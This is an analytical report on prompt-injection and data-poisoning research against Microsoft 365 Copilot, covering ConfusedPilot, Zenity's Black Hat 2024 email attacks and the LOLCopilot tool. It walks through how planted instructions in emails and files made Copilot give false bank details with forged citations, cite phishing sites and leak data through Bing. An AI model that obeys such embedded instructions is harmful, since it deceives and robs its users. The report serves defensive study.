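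When the first attack was already in place, the other two took only 38 to 138 seconds. This would make sense if the researchers added the new sentences to files that Copilot had already indexed, because Microsoft says that its index picks up changes to existing documents immediately but adds new files on shared SharePoint sites only once a day. A user quoted Microsoft's wording in June 2024, before the paper appeared, in reply to 3132132 (2023), in *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh*.

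But the daily schedule doesn't fit the first column, where new files took effect within minutes. Copilot may have found them through ordinary keyword search before they reached the semantic index.

In the test with 500 genuine documents and five planted ones, the researchers reduced the number of genuine documents the attacker could open from 500 to 250. The first attack then took 587 seconds instead of 336. They attribute the increase to access control, but Copilot searches with Bob's permissions, so it isn't clear why Eve's should matter after she has planted her files.

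### Answers drawn from deleted documents

Copilot searches an index prepared in advance, because reading every file for each question would be slow. The index can therefore still contain text from a deleted file. The researchers describe two ways this could cause harm.

In one test, Eve deletes her false report before Bob asks about sales. Copilot still answers from the report's indexed text and gives him a link to an error page. ConfusedPilot concludes that Bob can't discover who wrote the report. But in the printed example, the answer names Alice as the author, while the label on the dead link still names Eve. The label would give Bob a clue, although he might wrongly accuse Alice. This part of the paper reads like a draft, and one version still has "NEEDS REWRITTEN" in the heading.

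The other case involves a real secret. Someone accidentally shares a confidential document with the wrong person and withdraws it before that person opens it. This would normally do no harm, but Copilot may have indexed the document in the meantime and could reveal its contents.

The researchers measured how long deleted information remained available. They tested both deleting a whole file and removing only the relevant text from it. They also asked Copilot to write the information into a new document.

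| What someone deleted | Seconds it stayed in Copilot's answers | Seconds Copilot could still put it in a new document |
|---|---|---|
| False text, with the file left in place | 74.4 | 38.8 |
| The whole file containing the false text | 42.4 | Copilot could not do this |
| Genuine text, with the file left in place | 183.4 | 143.2 |
| The whole file containing the genuine text | 164.2 | Copilot could not do this |

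These delays are so short that Eve could use them only by deleting the whole file less than a minute before Bob asked his question. She would do better to delete it after he had his answer. His citation would then point to a missing file, however quickly Copilot updated its index.

False information could last much longer if Bob used it in his own document. Copilot might later retrieve that document for someone else, who would see an honest colleague's name on the false figures. The error would remain even if Eve deleted her original. The researchers call this a cascading attack. They say they successfully combined two attacks, using a deleted report that also took priority over others. They give no numbers, and they did not follow the false information through a real company.

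The experiment doesn't quite match the scenario of an accidentally shared secret. The researchers deleted information, whereas a person who has shared a file by mistake would usually keep the file and withdraw permission to read it. Copilot is supposed to check permissions as well as search its index, so withdrawing access could have a different effect from deleting the information.

It may sometimes take much longer. Zeeshan (2025), in *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, asked why a custom Copilot chatbot kept answering from files after the user had lost access to them. A member of Microsoft's external staff replied that permission changes in SharePoint can take 24 to 48 hours to take full effect in the index. This figure comes from one support forum reply rather than a measurement.

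Microsoft gives a 24-hour limit for data that reaches Copilot through connectors, which bring in content from other services. In 2026 it introduced more frequent permission updates for connectors, according to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025).

Search results could also be out of date without Copilot. In January 2024, Justin_Gaultier (2024), in *Sharepoint*, asked why a deleted file still appeared in search results, and another user answered that the index could take hours or days to update. In ordinary search, the user sees an old title and a link that fails, but Copilot can put the old contents into its answer.

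### The proposed defenses and their costs

The researchers recommend checking retrieved documents for malicious text before they reach the model. They mention Prompt Shields, a Microsoft tool that looks for signs of prompt injection. They acknowledge that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks and block some harmless documents.

Eve's sentences are difficult to filter out because legitimate documents contain similar ones. Lawyers routinely write that a document is confidential, and an accountant who corrects a report may well say that it replaces all earlier versions. Removing such documents would hide some of the company's most important files, but allowing them could let Eve's report through too.

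A stricter approach would prevent the model from following any instruction in retrieved text, but the researchers object that some of these instructions are useful. For example, a user might ask Copilot to summarize last season's sales by following the company's guide to writing summaries. Copilot would then have to follow the guide and ignore any commands in the sales report.

The researchers want information flow control inside the model. Software would label each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it, then track those labels as the model worked. An answer based on secret or untrusted text would carry a warning or never reach the user. The idea is well established in operating systems and programming languages, but the researchers knew of no working version for the inside of a language model.

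CaMeL, one of the protections Chang and colleagues tested, applies a related idea outside the model. It can restrict what an assistant does with untrusted text, but Bob still wouldn't know whose sales figures are right.

The obvious remedy for deleted files is to update the index immediately after every change, but the researchers say this would take more computing power and slow down Copilot's answers. They think some delay in updating the index is acceptable if the documents aren't very secret or if people treat Copilot's answers only as advice.

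Citations might be easier to protect than answers. The software that assembles the prompt could list every file it used, regardless of what the model wrote. Bob would then see Eve's report in the list even if the report contained an instruction not to cite it. The list might be long, though, and some of the files on it would have had no effect on the answer.

The project page also gives advice for companies that can't change Copilot themselves. They can use Microsoft's Purview tools to separate groups of employees and their data, mark people who may be a threat, and monitor the use of AI. Employees should check what Copilot tells them. These measures have drawbacks too. If Copilot can search fewer files, it will miss some useful ones, and if Bob has to check every figure in the original report, Copilot saves him less time.

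### How much access control would help

SPARK Lab says that ConfusedPilot also affects RAG systems other than Microsoft 365 Copilot. On its page, the lab reports the same behavior in systems that use Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, and mostly blames companies that set up access control and data security badly. The paper contains no results for those other systems. The general claim is plausible, because any assistant that puts documents into a prompt can receive a false or malicious one. The time measurements, however, depend on how Microsoft built its index.

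The emphasis on access control is less convincing. Eve's attack requires no mistake in the company's settings, because she is an employee sharing a sales report with two colleagues, which is routine. Only the case of the accidentally shared secret involves a permissions mistake. The paper puts more weight on the design of language models, which don't separate instructions from data.

Better access control could still reduce the number of possible attackers. A company might let only the finance team write to the folder with official sales reports, and have Copilot answer sales questions from that folder alone. Eve's report would then not affect Copilot's answer to Bob, even if she shared it with him. But someone would have to decide which folder is authoritative for each subject, and Copilot would miss useful information in other folders.

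Outside experts gave The Stack similar suggestions. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro recommended that RAG systems use a closed collection to which employees can't freely add instructions. This would suit a chatbot that answers from a staff handbook, but it would make Microsoft 365 Copilot much less useful, because its users want answers from their colleagues' recent emails and documents.

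Several of the other experts worked for companies that sold related products. Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j said the solution was to add a knowledge graph, a more carefully organized form of data. The paper didn't test this approach. Peter Garraghan, a computer science professor who also ran the AI security company Mindgard, said the weakness was inherent in how RAG systems work and difficult to protect against.

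### What the publicity added

Symmetry Systems described the research in stronger terms than the paper did. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a post for the company, lists four key findings:

| Symmetry's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The attack needs only basic access | The example supports this. Eve only has to share a file that Copilot can find. |
| It affects all major RAG systems | The paper's experiments cover only Microsoft 365 Copilot. |
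| It can persist after someone removes the malicious content | False information stayed in answers for 42 to 74 seconds. It could last longer if someone copied it into another document. |
| It bypasses current AI security measures | It got past Copilot's own protections. The researchers recommend Prompt Shields but report no test of it. |

Mandy also warns that persistent false information could lead to a series of poor decisions over time. That could happen if people copy the information into new documents, but the delay of about a minute in Copilot's index is too short to cause it. According to the post, some technical details were withheld because the attack was sensitive, although the paper prints Eve's sentences in full.

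The post adds, without giving a source, that 65% of Fortune 500 companies were using RAG systems or planning to. The figure doesn't show how many already had such a system or how many used Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* repeated the figure, along with the claims about persistence and security measures, but did not mention how short the measured delays were.

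On October 23, 2024, Symmetry Systems (2024) announced an add-on to protect customers against ConfusedPilot. The company said the add-on would find suspicious documents, monitor changes to files and watch for unusual prompts. Tiwari said in the announcement that the attacks were as easy as uploading a file and difficult to defend against, and that his company's product now provided "robust protection". The announcement includes no test results for the product.

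## Black Hat 2024: one outside email that controls Copilot's reply

On August 8, 2024, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury showed that an outsider could mislead Copilot's users with a single email. Bargury was a co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity and had earlier worked at Microsoft as a security architect. Unlike Bargury's outsider, Eve, the attacker in ConfusedPilot, worked for the company and could share files with her colleagues.

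Bargury's slides for the Black Hat talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* begin with an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account. They then list two steps still missing, getting in from outside and sending data out. An imaginary chief executive accepts the risk because it is "only internal after all". The rest of the talk used three demonstrations to cover an attacker with no account. Zenity Labs credits two of them to Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who had written the poisoned files, and the third to Gal Malka, both colleagues of Bargury.

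### Getting into the prompt from outside

The slides list three sources of text for Copilot's prompt: what the user types, web search results, and the company's mail, chats and files. An attacker can exploit the first two only by tricking the user. But anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot will search it along with the rest of the mailbox.

Calendar invitations would also work, and so would Teams messages from other companies, even messages the user hadn't accepted. According to the Black Hat talk, Copilot didn't distinguish these outsiders from colleagues. One slide shows messages from a real Kris Smith and a fake one. An outsider could therefore use a colleague's name, and Copilot might attribute the message to that colleague.

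The victim didn't have to open the email either. Leaving suspicious messages unopened would not protect employees, because Copilot would still read the email.

The attacker had to guess what the victim would ask. This was easy if the victim used Microsoft's suggested request for an email summary, because the planted email only had to be among the messages Copilot fetched. For narrower subjects, Zenity used the method Sharbat had tested on files, putting the expected question at the top of the email and the instructions below it.

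| Demonstration | What the victim asks Copilot | What the victim must do before any harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| False bank details | What a supplier's bank details are | Send a payment |
| Phishing link | How to open a Microsoft administration site | Click a citation and trust the site |
| Data sent out through Bing | For a summary of their email | Click a citation |

### False bank details with a genuine source

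Sharbat's files about the company Gamma had only made Copilot print emojis or change the subject. The bank-details demonstration reached the goal he had set himself, a false account number, and added a convincing source. It works like this:

1. The attacker writes an email about a supplier called TechCorp Solutions. It contains the expected question, an account number belonging to the attacker, and instructions for Copilot.
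2. The attacker sends it to an employee, who can ignore it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot for TechCorp's bank details. Copilot retrieves the email, along with a genuine file on the subject.
4. The instructions tell Copilot to use only the email as its source, and to cite it with one particular marker.
5. Copilot gives the attacker's account number. Below it, the employee sees a citation to the genuine file.

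This attack needed a genuine file to provide the citation, whereas in Sharbat's earlier tests a genuine spreadsheet had been an obstacle because Copilot selected it over his file.

Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains why this was possible. The researchers looked at the messages that Microsoft's servers sent to the Copilot chat window. Each message held the answer as the user would see it and a hidden version closer to what the model had written. In place of each citation, the hidden version had a short marker containing a number. Copilot's software kept a numbered list of the sources it had retrieved and replaced each marker with the matching source.

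The model could therefore put any number after any sentence. The software looked up the numbered source but evidently did not check whether it supported the sentence. When the researchers asked Copilot for extra markers, it displayed sources that it had retrieved but would not otherwise have cited.

According to the Black Hat presentation, the model never saw the details of the sources that the software sent to the chat window. This probably explains the mismatch in the bank-details answer. The email told the model to refer to it by a certain number, but the software's list assigned that number to the genuine file.

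Zenity Labs found that Copilot could display only sources it had already retrieved for the conversation, so an attacker couldn't make one up this way. The attacker also had to choose the citation number without seeing the victim's list of sources. If the wrong file had that number, the citation might look irrelevant, and if the email itself had it, the citation would expose the attack. Zenity demonstrated that the guess can succeed but doesn't report how often it did.

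The forged citation would fool someone who only glances at it. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that the source was valid information the victim had created. An employee who opened the file would find the right account number and see that Copilot had given a different one. But people have less reason to open a file they recognize, especially one they wrote, and Copilot is supposed to make opening it unnecessary.

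This makes the attack more deceptive than Eve's. Copilot's answer to Bob had no citation, which might make a careful user suspicious, while the victim here sees an answer that looks correct.

Software could catch this forgery by checking, before it displays the citation, whether the account number in the answer appears in the cited file. The same check would be much harder for a summary, which rarely shares exact wording with its source.

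Even without a forged citation, the attack would resemble an old fraud in which a criminal emails a company and pretends that a supplier has changed its bank account. Many accounting departments guard against this by phoning the supplier before they change any payment details. That call would stop the new version too, as long as employees still make it when the account number comes from Copilot instead of an email.

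### A citation that leads to a phishing site

Malka's demonstration targeted people who manage their company's software. The victim asked Copilot how to reach the Power Platform admin center, a Microsoft site for controlling apps and automated tasks. An account with access to that site would be valuable to an attacker.

The planted email makes Copilot search Bing for a site with a similar name that the researchers control. Copilot then leaves out the search results and prints only a short line inviting the user to open the admin center, with a citation marker at the end. The software turns the marker into a link to the researchers' site.

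Searching Bing got around one of Microsoft's defenses. By August 2024, Copilot had stopped displaying web addresses that the model wrote, which stopped Rehberger's attack. But citations to web pages still had to be links so that users could check them. The planted email therefore got a working link into the reply by making Copilot find the site and cite it.

This shows a gap in some of Bargury's own advice. Zenity Labs recommends that AI applications avoid displaying links and images, or at least restrict them with a Content Security Policy. Removing the links that a model writes doesn't help much if the model can choose which page the software links to. A developer would also have to remove web citations or allow them only for approved sites.

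The attack worked only if web search was on and Bing had indexed the phishing site. Search engines remove many phishing sites once someone reports them, so the attacker would have to use the site before that happened or make it look harmless to Bing. The victim also had to click the citation without noticing the unfamiliar address. Someone who had asked for a link to that site would expect to click one, so the request to click would seem less odd than in Rehberger's attack, where the victim had asked for a document's key points.

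### One bit through Bing

The demonstration that sent data out is in an appendix to the slides. Zenity Labs describes it as finding sensitive data and sending it through Bing search results. The method was more indirect than Copilot passing the data to Bing for an attacker to read there, and it could carry very little data.

Copilot couldn't send data out by visiting an attacker's site, because it read only what Bing had stored about a page. Bargury's blog, mbgsec (2024), lists this design as one way to make web search safer. The demonstration still leaks a small amount of information through Copilot's choice between existing pages.

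Willison describes the version in Sharbat's video:

1. The victim asks Copilot to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions.
2. Following the instructions, Copilot searches the company's files to find out whether Microsoft's earnings for a certain quarter were above $53 billion.
3. If the answer is yes, Copilot searches Bing for one post on Bargury's blog. If it is no, Copilot searches for another.
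4. Copilot leaves out the summary. It prints a line saying that the summary is behind a link, followed by a citation to the post it found.
5. The victim clicks the citation, and the browser requests that post. Whoever runs the site can see which post the browser requested, and so learns the answer.

Copilot's search alone gave the attacker no information, because Bing answered from its own index. The victim therefore had to click, as Willison points out, which makes this a one-click attack like Rehberger's. Zenity doesn't mention a click in its short description.

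It also carried far less than Rehberger's link. Suppose the attacker prepares N pages, one for each possible answer. The amount of information in Copilot's choice is at most

log₂ N bits,

where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The demonstration had two pages, so it carried log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the attacker already had a good idea of the answer, they learned less. Someone 90% sure of a "yes" would gain only about 0.47 bits on average.

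To learn more from one click, the attacker needs many more pages:

| What the attacker wants to learn | Pages needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One digit | 10 | 3.3 |
| Three lowercase letters | 17,576 | 14.1 |
| A five-digit number | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| A six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Every extra letter multiplies the number of pages needed by 26, so this method could never carry a whole email. Rehberger's link could carry one because the model wrote the stolen text into the address. An attacker with only two pages could instead ask yes-or-no questions and identify a number between one and a million in 20 steps. But each step would need another request to Copilot and another click, and a victim who never got their summary would soon give up.

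Just before the earnings demonstration, after two slides that show a web page of Bargury's called c2w, a slide reads "17 bits of information!" The slides do not explain what the number counts. It can't refer to the earnings question, which had only two possible answers. If it refers to a choice of pages, there would be 2¹⁷, or 131,072, of them, enough for any five-digit number but not for a six-digit login code. A short program could create that many pages, but getting Bing to index them all would be harder.

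Still, one bit can be valuable. A trader could profit from knowing, before a company announces its earnings, whether they are above a certain figure. The attacker could also ask whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer or dismiss a particular person. In such cases the attacker needs to know what to ask but doesn't need to read any documents.

In 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published a one-click attack that extracted much more data from Copilot through Bing. The attack put the title of an email into a web address the attacker controlled and made Bing's image search fetch a picture from that address, so the attacker didn't need to prepare a page for each answer.

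### Is it like remote code execution?

Zenity called the attack "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on someone else's computer. Bargury accepted that Copilot doesn't run code in these attacks, but argued that following instructions, using functions and combining them amounts to much the same thing.

Zenity Labs bases the argument on how the orchestrator works. An ordinary application can follow only the paths its developers wrote, while Copilot arranges its functions differently for each request. Bargury compares this to assembling a small application for one question and then throwing it away. The user's request serves as the specification, so if planted text replaces it, Copilot assembles the application the attacker specified.

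The earnings demonstration supports this comparison because the instructions did more than corrupt an answer. They had Copilot search the company's files, compare a number, choose between two web searches based on the result, and print a link. Sharbat wrote them in English, but a programmer would recognize them as a short program with a condition.

The attacker still had much less power than the name suggests. Code on a hacked computer can usually do anything the hacked program has permission to do, including installing more software. Copilot could use only the functions Microsoft or the customer had given it. Black Hat describes the attacker as fully controlling Copilot's behavior, but by default Copilot could only search and write a reply. However, plugins could add much more dangerous actions, and the company search reached everything the victim could open, which is more than many programs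 can read.

The sender of the email has to write all the instructions in advance, wait until the victim asks the right question, and learns nothing unless the victim clicks. By contrast, an intruder who can run code often sees the results at once and sends new commands in response.

In another way, the comparison makes the problem look too easy to fix. A programmer can usually correct a bug that allows remote code execution, and the same attack will then fail every time. But if Microsoft blocks one planted instruction, an attacker can reword it. Bargury wrote that finding a new wording would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most, though he gave no measurements. He predicted that such attacks would continue as long as AI applications lacked a strong boundary between data and instructions. The attack on Copilot that Embrace The Red published in 2026 supports his prediction.

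Bargury also wrote that the flaw is in the application, not the language model. This is a useful point because it draws attention to defenses other than a better-behaved model. An attacker could have stolen nothing through the same model if Microsoft hadn't connected it to the company's mail and files, and a developer can limit the damage by requiring the user's consent before sensitive actions. But the application is vulnerable because the model may follow text in an email, so it seems more accurate to blame the combination of application and model.

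### No prior access, and defenses that failed

According to Zenity Labs, the attacker needed "no prior access or knowledge of your systems", only a single email, Teams message or calendar invitation. The part about access is right, because none of the three demonstrations required an account at the victim's company, a stolen password or a shared file.

The attacker needed some knowledge of how Copilot works. Zenity's email relied on labels and function names that Sharbat had recovered in July, and the researchers refined its wording by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. A criminal could do the same with their own subscription, without touching the victim's systems. The bank-details attack also requires knowing or guessing which supplier the victim will pay. Companies often name their suppliers and partners publicly, so this isn't a great obstacle, but it makes the attack harder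 to send to thousands of companies at once.

Press coverage sometimes made the attack sound more automatic than it was. Schwartz reported Bargury as saying that attackers could lead victims to phishing sites even if the victims didn't open emails or click on links. The victim could leave the planted email unopened, but in both the phishing and the Bing demonstrations they had to click the citation in Copilot's answer.

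Zenity also claimed that, as of August 11, 2024, Microsoft's controls neither stopped nor detected the attack. It named Purview, Prompt Shields, and E5, a Microsoft 365 subscription with extra security features. The researchers counted ten protective mechanisms inside Copilot and wrote that none of them prevented the attack.

The demonstrations are good evidence that at least one email got past the protections inside Copilot. They are weaker evidence about the separate products, because Zenity doesn't describe how it set them up or how many emails it tried. A detector might miss this carefully designed email and still catch many cruder ones. ConfusedPilot had recommended Prompt Shields, among other defenses, without testing it, so Zenity's result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how well the tool works.

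Bargury explained in his interview with Schwartz that Microsoft's products could detect unusual behavior, such as a user account holding many conversations with Copilot in an apparent attempt to find a working injection. An outsider who has perfected the text elsewhere sends it only once, he said, so there is no such pattern to detect.

He also complained that customers couldn't properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product, and that outside security companies had to figure out Copilot's internals on their own. Zenity, one of those companies, would have benefited from more open access. The complaint could still be fair, since a customer who can't see which emails entered a prompt would struggle to investigate a false answer.

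### Treating the email as malware

Bargury proposed the term "promptware", modeled on "malware", for content with hidden malicious instructions. He hoped the term would persuade companies to give such content the same attention as malware, with staff responsible for it, tools for finding it and an acceptance that some of it will get through.

Zenity Labs based its advice for defending Copilot on the history of antivirus software. Early products compared files with a list of known malware, and attackers got around them by changing the files slightly. Newer products watch what programs do and step in when they act suspiciously. Bargury wanted a similar change for Copilot. He thought that collecting malicious wordings was pointless, and that defenders should watch what Copilot does after reading an email and build controls into Microsoft 365 that can stop it. He also argued that a stranger's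 email with hidden instructions shouldn't reach the prompt at all.

A program that compared Copilot's searches with the user's request might have caught two of the demonstrations, whatever wording the attacker had used. When a user asks for a summary of their email, Copilot has little reason to search the company's files for earnings and then the web for a particular blog.

The bank-details attack would be harder to catch. Copilot searched for the supplier's details, read some documents and replied with an account number and a citation, as it would have without the attack. A monitoring program would need to detect that the number came from a source other than the one cited.

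Keeping promptware out of the prompt is also harder than keeping malware off a computer. Few office workers need to receive unknown programs by email, so a company can easily block most of them. But ordinary emails are full of instructions, and many ask the reader to ignore an earlier message or use new bank details. Hidden text is more suspicious, and a filter could reasonably look for it. An attacker could respond by leaving the text visible in an email that few people will open.

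Zenity sold the kind of protection Bargury recommended, and advertised it on its pages about the talk. That doesn't make his proposal wrong, and he admitted that promptware would remain a "cat and mouse game". But he presented no test showing that watching Copilot's behavior would work better than filtering its inputs.

### The MITRE case study

In March 2025, the bank-details demonstration entered MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that the American research organization MITRE maintains. The case study breaks the attack into 14 steps, each with a named technique:

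| Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Preparation (6 steps) | The researchers find out that Copilot searches unopened email, gain access to a copy of Copilot, identify its separators and function names, and write the text to be retrieved and the instructions |
| Delivery (3 steps) | They send the email with the malicious part hidden, and it stays in the mailbox until a search finds it |
| The victim's question (4 steps) | Copilot takes the text for a genuine document, follows the instructions, ignores its other sources and displays a misleading citation |
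| Harm (1 step) | The victim may send money to the wrong account |

A breakdown like this helps a company see where it could stop the attack. It could look for hidden text when the email arrives, check the citation after Copilot answers, or require a phone call before the payment. Any one of these is enough if it works. MITRE also treats the waiting email as a way of staying in the victim's system, since the instructions can take effect each time Copilot retrieves it. Correcting one false answer would therefore not end the attack if the email stayed in place.

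Zenity helped to create the case study, so it is not independent confirmation. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* explains that the two organizations worked on it together and added eight new techniques to the catalog, several drawn from this attack. Citation manipulation became its own category, which covers both invented citations and real ones attached to the wrong information. Zenity had managed only the second with Copilot.

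Zenity writes in its summary that the victim transfers the money and suffers a loss, while MITRE says only that making the payment could cause financial harm. MITRE files the case as an "exercise", its label for demonstrations by researchers. It uses "incident" for cases such as a real intruder using OpenAI's service to control hacked computers. No real employee paid anyone in Zenity's demonstration, and the researchers did not test how many people would.

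Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, likewise warned that the demonstrations were not evidence that criminals were widely using these attacks. She added that Microsoft's competitors were building the same kind of assistant, and that a security architect at Nvidia had described similar weaknesses in other AI applications at the conference. These reports make it more likely that Zenity had found a general problem, but they don't show how often anyone exploited it.

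MITRE's catalog also includes an attack on Slack's AI assistant that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated 12 days after Bargury's talk. A post in a public Slack channel could make the assistant copy a secret key from a private channel into a link. The link's text asked the user to log in again, and clicking it would send the key to the attacker.

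## Black Hat 2024: Copilot as a tool inside a hijacked account

The first half of Bargury's talk was about an attacker who had already taken over an employee's account, for example by stealing the password, whereas his single-email attack worked from outside the company. Security engineers call what an attacker does after such a takeover post-compromise activity.

An attacker who has hijacked an employee's account can open Copilot and ask it questions without planting any text. Copilot searches with the employee's permissions and shows the answers on the attacker's screen. The Black Hat slides still list sending data out as a missing step, but an attacker who can copy the answers by hand hardly needs it.

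Attackers "live off the land" when they use tools the company already has instead of bringing their own. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) gives PowerShell scripts and remote access software as common examples. Attackers who do this don't have to install malware that antivirus software might catch, and much of their activity looks like ordinary work. Bargury called his talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* because he thought Copilot could be used the same way.

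### What LOLCopilot automated

At the conference, Bargury released LOLCopilot, a program that automatically sends questions to Copilot. It is part of power-pwn, a free collection of security testing tools. According to Zenity Labs' *power-pwn*, the collection first appeared at Black Hat in 2023 as a way to test Power Platform, Microsoft's system for building apps and automating tasks.

Microsoft had not documented any way for an outside program to chat with Copilot. Zenity Labs' *Access Copilot for M365 through the terminal*, published about a month before the talk, describes how the researchers studied the messages that the Copilot web page exchanged with Microsoft's servers, then wrote a program that signed in as the user and sent the same kind of messages. The program could send Copilot a long list of questions without anyone typing them.

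LOLCopilot had three main parts:

| Part | What it gets from Copilot |
|---|---|
| Whoami | The employee's name, job title, manager, weekly schedule and frequent contacts, the files and SharePoint sites they can open, any access to financial data, and emails, including ones about password resets |
| Dump | The contents of emails and SharePoint sites, and any passwords or other login details |
| Spear phishing | The employee's latest exchange with each contact, and a reply written in the employee's style |

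The first part is named after the command that Rehberger had also compared to Copilot's knowledge of its user. lanasalameh1 (2024) documented it in *Modules* the day before the talk. The username presumably belongs to Lana Salameh, the Zenity engineer who made the spear-phishing demonstrations.

Each piece of information helps an intruder decide what to do next. The job title and manager suggest which requests would seem normal from this account. The schedule shows when the employee will be too busy to notice anything odd. Emails about password resets reveal which other services the employee uses, and can sometimes be used to get into them.

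The dump part starts from the whoami results, according to another of lanasalameh1's *Modules* pages (2024), so the program can find out which sites the account can reach before it tries to collect their contents. Zenity gives no figures for how much of a mailbox it recovered. Copilot seems better suited to finding the few messages worth copying. It is probably not a good way to copy everything, because it retrieves a limited amount of text for each request and may shorten or change that text in the answer.

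Schwartz described LOLCopilot as a tool for prompt injection, but the functions in Zenity's documentation mainly rely on ordinary questions. Lazzaro made this point at the time, writing that the attacks used Copilot as Microsoft had designed it to be used. A filter for malicious instructions would have little to flag in a request for a list of frequent contacts.

According to Black Hat, the tool worked with the default settings in any company that had Copilot. The intruder still needed an account with access to Copilot, and in 2024 many companies were paying for only a few. That limit did not necessarily make them much safer. In one slide, Bargury jokes about a "low risk" trial with just 100 users, the entire executive team.

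Releasing the tool publicly helped criminals as well as security teams. The Stack counted it among a growing number of free tools for attacking AI systems. Bargury presented it as a tool for red teams, who attack a company with its permission to find its weaknesses. The main work was learning how to communicate with Copilot from a program, and Zenity had already explained much of that in July. As of 2026, mbrg's *Power Pwn* collection still included a part for testing Copilot.

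### The email Jane was expecting

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. A spear phishing email targets a particular person and uses details about them to be more convincing. Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* shows how Copilot can supply those details.

The example uses Kris and Jane again, but this time Jane is a target, and the attacker has taken over Kris's account:

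1. The attacker asks Copilot who Kris works with most. It names Jane Smith and an account called Admin.
2. The attacker asks for Jane's email address and her latest exchange with Kris. It turns out that she is waiting for him to send her a file containing the company guidelines.
3. The attacker asks who else received copies of that exchange, and learns that a group called the Lions Team did.
4. Copilot drafts a reply to Jane.
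5. The attacker attaches a malicious file named "Company guidelines", copies in the Lions Team and sends the email from Kris's account.
6. The attacker does the same for the next contact.

Futurism described a video of the manual version in which Copilot also wrote in the hacked employee's style and found the exact subject line of the last email to Jane.

The usual advice about phishing would not help Jane much, because the email comes from a colleague's real account, concerns a real conversation and includes a file she asked for. She might catch the attack by phoning Kris, but she has no obvious reason to. The company's software could still block the attachment if it recognized the file as malicious, but Zenity's example doesn't test this.

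If Jane opens the file and the attacker gains control of her account, the attacker can query Copilot with her permissions and write to her contacts. Moving through a company this way is called lateral movement. Copying in the Lions Team gives the attacker more chances, since any member might open the file.

Zenity automated the process with a program that sent Copilot the same questions about each contact in turn and extracted the draft from each answer. Copilot couldn't send email by default, so the program or the attacker had to send each message through Kris's account.

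An attacker working by hand can read the message to Jane and fix anything that sounds wrong before sending it. Automation removes that check, so a mistake by Copilot could go straight to a colleague who knows what Kris really said. Sending hundreds of emails also gives hundreds of people a chance to ask Kris about them, so a careful attacker might prefer to write to a few well-chosen people.

### What Copilot added to a stolen account

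Copilot gave the intruder no access that the account didn't already have. Someone with Kris's account could search his mailbox for Jane's name and read the conversation about the guidelines. Criminals could also automate data collection from a stolen account without an AI assistant. Black Hills Information Security's *Introducing GraphRunner* presents a toolset that explores such accounts and gathers data from Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams.

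Copilot mainly helped the intruder by doing some of the reading. An ordinary search can find every email that contains the word "guidelines", but the intruder has to know to look for it. Copilot could answer a question with no obvious keyword, such as "What is Jane waiting for?", by finding the recent exchange with her and working out the answer. It could also help an intruder who knows little about the business or doesn't write its language well.

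The intruder could get much of the same help by downloading Kris's mail and giving it to another language model, but that takes more work, and the download might set off an alarm. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* says that intruders used to spend time browsing sites and files, leaving access records that a competent security team could notice. Barracuda similarly argues that asking Copilot avoids suspicious searches and bulk downloads of email. Both companies sell security products meant to catch this sort of intruder.

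But questions to Copilot also leave a record. Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes for legal and compliance purposes, and Office 365 for IT Pros found the full answers easy to recover from them. A request for every email about passwords is better evidence of bad intent than a list of opened messages. The intruder may have finished before anyone checks these records, though.

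Zenity Labs recommends watching for unusual use of Microsoft's interfaces, looking for repeated patterns in Copilot conversations, and keeping a list of known hacking tools to block. Looking for repeated patterns should work well against LOLCopilot, because the program asks almost the same questions about every contact. An attacker could reword the questions or slow the program down, but slowing it down would lose some of the benefit of automation. Microsoft's monitoring for accounts that hold many Copilot conversations could also help, although it was little use against a single email from an outsider.

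Letting each employee open fewer files would also limit what an intruder can take. Varonis says that in most organizations people can access far more than they should. Stricter file permissions wouldn't have prevented the attack on Jane, however, because it used only Kris's own correspondence, which he needs for his job.

### Bargury's claim and Microsoft's reply

Bargury said a hacker might spend days writing one convincing email, but could use Copilot to produce hundreds in a few minutes. He also said he could do this with everyone the victim had ever spoken to. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) reports these claims and the reply from Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response.

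Misner said the risks were "similar to other post-compromise techniques", and that prevention and monitoring across a company's systems and accounts could reduce or stop such behavior. According to Lazzaro, Misner also said Microsoft appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems.

Misner was right that the attack begins with a stolen account, and that a company that prevents the theft prevents everything that follows, but this doesn't answer the claim about speed. If an intruder can do in an hour what used to take a week, the company has much less time to notice them, even if every step is familiar.

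Neither side published a measurement. Zenity's written example has only two contacts, Jane and Admin. It shows that the loop can move from one person to the next, but it doesn't show that the loop can handle hundreds.

A rough calculation suggests that "a few minutes" was optimistic for the loop Zenity describes. It needs about three answers from Copilot per contact: one about the latest exchange, one about who was copied in, and one containing the draft. For 200 contacts, Copilot would have to produce 600 answers, or two every second to finish in five minutes. If each answer took ten seconds and the program asked one question at a time, the job would take 100 minutes. Running several conversations at once could shorten this, unless Microsoft limited them.

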